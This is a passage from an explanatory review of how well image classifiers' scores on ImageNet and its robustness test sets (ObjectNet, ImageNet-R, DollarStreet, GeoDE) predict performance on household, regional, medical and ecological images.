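No method changed the drop much: it was 22.5 points for the standard network and between 22.1 and 23.4 for all the others. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K gave the best average on the altered sets, 58.3, but it raised the ordinary score by the same amount. Someone choosing a network for this task would have learned little from its ImageNet-R score and a lot from its score on ordinary clothing photographs.

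### Household objects in unusual positions

Photographs posted online tend to show a chair upright, from the front and in a room where chairs belong. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid these patterns by telling people how to take each picture. Workers on Mechanical Turk chose an object they had at home, and an animation on their phones showed how to turn it and where to hold the camera. Each set of instructions randomly combined one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations. Of 95,824 photographs, 50,000 passed the checks. These show 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes.

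On those 113 ObjectNet classes, six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to the best of 2018, were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet photographs. Seven people who were asked what was in the pictures were right about 95% of the time. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between their accuracy on the two datasets didn't close.

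Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the three controls. They ranked the rooms, viewpoints and rotations for each class from best to worst, and found that ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 15 between viewpoints and 20 between rotations. But ranking alone can create such gaps. Each class has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room. If the room made no difference and accuracy were 29%, as it was for ResNet-152, chance would still produce a gap of roughly 13 to 15 points between the best and worst rooms. The overall loss is real, but the breakdown is weak evidence about how much backgrounds contribute to it.

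The size of the loss is also disputed. According to *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, Barbu and colleagues confused recognising an object with finding it, because they gave the classifiers whole cluttered scenes instead of images cropped to the object. Barbu and colleagues describe the objects as mostly centred and rarely hidden, with many backgrounds that aren't particularly cluttered. Each description can be true of some of the photographs. The reanalysis's objection resembles the one about extra objects in ImageNet-A.

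Retraining ResNet-152's final layer on 64 ObjectNet photographs per class raised its accuracy on ObjectNet only from 29% to 50%. The best early CLIP model reached 72.3% without training on any ObjectNet photographs. This result is better evidence of broad improvement than CLIP's score on ImageNet-R, because people took the ObjectNet photographs specially for the test, and the web images CLIP trained on are unlikely to include many scenes like an upside-down teapot in a bathroom.

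### Homes around the world

Progress on these test sets has not carried over evenly to photographs of household objects from different regions. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, tested 98 models on two collections of such photographs. DollarStreet has 38,000 from 54 countries, and GeoDE has 61,000 from six regions. For each test set, they fitted a line relating the models' accuracy on it to their accuracy on ImageNet, and used the slope as the rate of progress.

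| Test set | Points gained per ImageNet point | Difference between weakest and best models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 1.50 | 73.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 1.46 | 51.8 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.37 | 63.0 points |
| ImageNetV2 | 1.18 | 37.7 points |
| DollarStreet | 0.53 | 18.9 points |

Models that scored 10 points higher on ImageNet scored 15 points higher on ImageNet-R but only about 5 points higher on DollarStreet. Scores on GeoDE improved by 33.5 points overall, also much less than on ImageNet-R.

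Accuracy was highest in Europe and lowest in Africa. For ResNets the difference averaged 14.5 points on DollarStreet and 5.0 on GeoDE, and for the best CLIP model it was 17.0 and 6.5. Richards and colleagues report that the DollarStreet difference more than tripled between the weakest and the best models. Some of that increase arises because the weakest models' accuracy is too low everywhere for regions to differ by much. Suppose a weak model recognises 12% of objects in European homes and 6% in African ones, and a better model recognises 45% and 28%. The difference has grown from 6 points to 17, but the African figure has risen from half of the European one to almost two thirds. The better model is fairer if fairness is measured by the ratio, but less fair if it is measured by the difference. Accuracy averaged across regions would show neither.

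Methods that help on ImageNet-R didn't reliably narrow the regional differences on DollarStreet and GeoDE. The preprint of *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) includes a ResNet-50 trained to rely less on texture. Its regional difference was 16.2 points on DollarStreet, compared with 15.2 for the ordinary network, and 4.7 on GeoDE, compared with 5.0. Of the five methods tested, only AugMix narrowed both differences, and only slightly. Larger models and larger training sets didn't narrow them.

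Retraining a vision transformer's final layer on household photographs worked far better. The regional difference fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points on DollarStreet and from 4.9 to 1.6 on GeoDE. The preprint lists DollarStreet as the source of the retraining photographs, while the conference version lists GeoDE. In either case, the difference also fell on the dataset that wasn't used for retraining.

Average accuracy on DollarStreet rose from 23.5% to 76.8% in the same experiment, so the transformer's earlier layers evidently already distinguished most of these objects. Much of the original failure may have come from matching DollarStreet's categories to ImageNet's class names, which Richards and colleagues had to do to test models without retraining. The slow progress may partly reflect this matching, because a model can't improve much on a test where the expected name doesn't fit the object.

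### Tasks with their own training data

Organisations often retrain a network on their own images, which avoids the problem of mismatched names. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) retrained 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six tasks that specialists had set up to solve practical problems. They tuned the training settings separately for each network. The table covers only networks above 70% on ImageNet. All scores are on a scale of 0 to 100, so a slope of 0.11 means that ten more points on ImageNet go with 1.1 more points on the task.

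| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Animals on wildlife cameras | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Melanoma in skin photographs | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Disease in cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Leaving out the weak networks makes the correlations look weaker than they should, because it reduces the variation that ImageNet accuracy could explain. The slopes don't have this bias, and four of the six are nearly flat. The networks had little room to improve on satellite images, since every network above 60% on ImageNet already classified at least 98.5% of them correctly.

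Models still had room to improve on the eye-disease task, since competitors in a public contest had reached 0.936 on its scoring scale, where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors. Adding colour and geometric distortions to the training images raised the score by about 0.03, or 3 points out of 100. Based on the slope, a model with ten more points of ImageNet accuracy is predicted to score a tenth of a point higher. When the researchers also added more images at a higher resolution, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the larger ResNet-152 scored 0.890.

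Earlier work by Kornblith and others found a close link between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on 12 other tasks. All 12 used images from the web, and the three researchers suspect that this explains the difference. A large enough model can learn what web pictures look like, but the web may contain few pictures resembling a particular clinic's retina scans. CLIP's results only partly fit this explanation. Its ViT-L/14 network beat all 19 others on four of the six tasks, but when the network design was held fixed, CLIP's training data clearly helped on only three.

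A study of newer models on ecology tasks found a similar result. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) compared 46 image networks on nine tasks, including identifying individual beluga whales, classifying plankton and naming the behaviour of animals in drone video. Stevens froze each network and trained only a simple classifier on its output. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the average score. The rank correlation between the two was 0.55 across all networks and 0.42 among those above 75% on ImageNet. The 95% confidence interval for the lower correlation is 0.15 to 0.65, so the decline could be chance.

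Stevens calculates from these correlations that the better of two networks on ImageNet has a 22% chance of being the worse one on ecology. Among the stronger networks, the chance is about 30%. The calculation is exact for a different rank correlation, Kendall's, which usually gives smaller values, so the true chances are probably higher, perhaps 31% and 36%.

The best network on ImageNet in his comparison, SigLIP 2, also had the highest average on the ecology tasks, but the order changed further down the ranking. DINOv2 and AIMv2 both scored 86.7% on ImageNet, but DINOv2 averaged 41.7 on the ecology tasks and AIMv2 averaged 36.9. In the 2025 comparison that accompanied DINOv3, DINOv2 also scored well above AIMv2 on ImageNet-A, but slightly below it on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Two networks are too few to establish which test set best predicts performance on the ecology tasks, but comparing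 all 46 in this way would be easy and more useful than another correlation with ImageNet.

### Whether one shift predicts another

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) studied this question more generally in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They collected 36 datasets for ten tasks, such as naming objects in photographs, sketches and clip art, and paired training sets with shifted test sets that had the same classes, forming 172 pairs. They then retrained and tested more than 31,000 networks of nine designs.

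Accuracy on ordinary and shifted images rose together on some pairs, close to the straight line that Taori and colleagues had found for ImageNetV2. On others, networks with nearly identical ordinary accuracy differed widely on the shifted images, or every network failed on them, or the two accuracies had no visible relation. Wenzel and colleagues never found a pair where better ordinary accuracy went with worse shifted accuracy. (Richards and colleagues cite a paper by Teney and others that reports such cases on real-world data.)

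Among measurements that need only the original dataset, ordinary accuracy best predicted accuracy on the shifted set. Accuracy on the task's other shifted sets was a better predictor and added information that ordinary accuracy lacked. Accuracy on artificially damaged images added little. Testing on several natural shifts therefore helps predict the result on a new one, at least when all of them involve the same classes. The study doesn't show whether a score on one set of classes, such as cartoons of lions, helps predict accuracy on very different ones, such as French pharmacies.

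*Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) compared networks trained without labels and found that ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNetV2, a repeat of ImageNet, but only about 0.6 with accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. The three sets therefore measure something that ImageNet accuracy misses. This could be a general ability to cope with change, or familiarity with drawings and skill at recognizing small objects.

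### General robustness, separate failures or familiar data

The scores could be evidence of general robustness. If a model does well on drawings, hard photographs and objects in odd positions without training on any of those tests, one broad improvement is a simpler explanation than several unrelated ones. The predictive value of other shifts in Wenzel and colleagues' study supports this, as does CLIP's score on ObjectNet. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt also found that, for four of the six practical tasks, a network's average on the other five predicted its result better than its ImageNet accuracy did. Some networks are therefore better than others across several tasks, even when the images don't come from the web.

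Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark score supports a claim about a wider task only together with explicit assumptions, for instance that results hold up on related images. For ImageNet, they find this assumption badly supported for absolute accuracy, which often falls sharply on new collections, but well supported for the ranking of models. Part of their evidence comes from ImageNot, a substitute for ImageNet with different images, on which six well-known methods brought gains similar to those on the original. In the ecology and medical results, however, the rankings changed too, so the claim about rankings seems safer for images collected from the web than for images in general.

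Hendrycks and colleagues reject a single robustness score. If one ability determined performance on every test, a method that improved it should help on all of them, but none of the methods they tried did. Their best evidence is that the augmentation methods that clearly helped on renditions barely reduced the drop in accuracy on French shopfronts. They suspect that researchers reached conflicting conclusions about robustness partly because each group promoted one benchmark over the others, and they recommend testing on several distribution shifts.

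The advice to test on a battery of shifts is sound, but a battery helps to the extent that some of its tests resemble the intended use. Across Richards and colleagues' 98 models, accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet improved quickly while accuracy on DollarStreet lagged behind. Testing on just the first three would have shown broad agreement and missed the models' weakness on images from African homes.

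On a third view, a test set measures robustness only relative to known training data. Sketches are a distribution shift for a network trained on photographs but not for one trained on millions of sketches, so a score of 90% can mean different things for the two. The experiments on domain contamination provide the main support for this view. The retraining result on household photographs also fits it, since a little relevant data narrowed the regional gaps more than any general robustness method did. Barbu and colleagues anticipated the problem in 2019 and put a red border one pixel wide around every ObjectNet picture so that others could search a training collection for copies, though this method can't find the millions of similar pictures that may matter more.

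A network can score well on ImageNet-R by training on drawings or by generalizing from photographs. The difference doesn't matter to someone who needs drawings labelled, but it matters to someone using the score to predict performance on shopfronts or X-rays, because training on drawings may not help with either. If the developer hasn't released the training data, an outsider can't tell which explains the score, and a few hundred labelled pictures from the intended use would be a better guide than all three test sets.
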